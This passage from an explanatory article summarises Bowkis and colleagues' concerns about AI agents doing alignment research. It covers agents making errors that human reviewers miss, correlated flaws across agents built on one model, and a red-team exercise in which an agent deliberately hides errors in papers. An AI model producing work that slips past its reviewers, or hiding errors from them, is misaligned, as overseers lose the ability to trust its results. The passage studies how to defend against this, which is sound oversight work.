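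People make mistakes on these tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' mistakes to be harder to find. Training rewards agents for work that human reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be ones reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to check for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. Agents could also produce far more research than anyone has time to read carefully.

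Agents built on the same model may also make the same errors. Suppose ten papers conclude that a model is safe, and each has an independent 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. The chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. But if there is a 5% chance that all ten rely on a false assumption that would make them miss the flaw, the chance that they all miss it is at least 5%. A funder that counted the papers as independent evidence would be far too confident that the model is safe.

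In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose mistakes like this. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers can't rely on that, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead to the release of a misaligned system before anyone noticed the error. They don't estimate how often this would happen, and some of the same problems affect human research. But the risk is a good reason to start with problems that have reliable tests, as Chen and colleagues did. Even then, someone has to decide whether passing those tests means a model is safe.

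As agents take over more of the research, Bowkis and colleagues expect people to end up in a role like a funding body's, directing the work and evaluating the results. In staged downselection, the judges who decide which projects advance already do this job. With agents doing the research, they would have more to read and less reason to assume that different results are independent.

Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find the errors. A funder could test its judges this way before asking them to rank agents' theoretical work. If the judges missed most of the planted errors, the funder would have little reason to trust their ranking.
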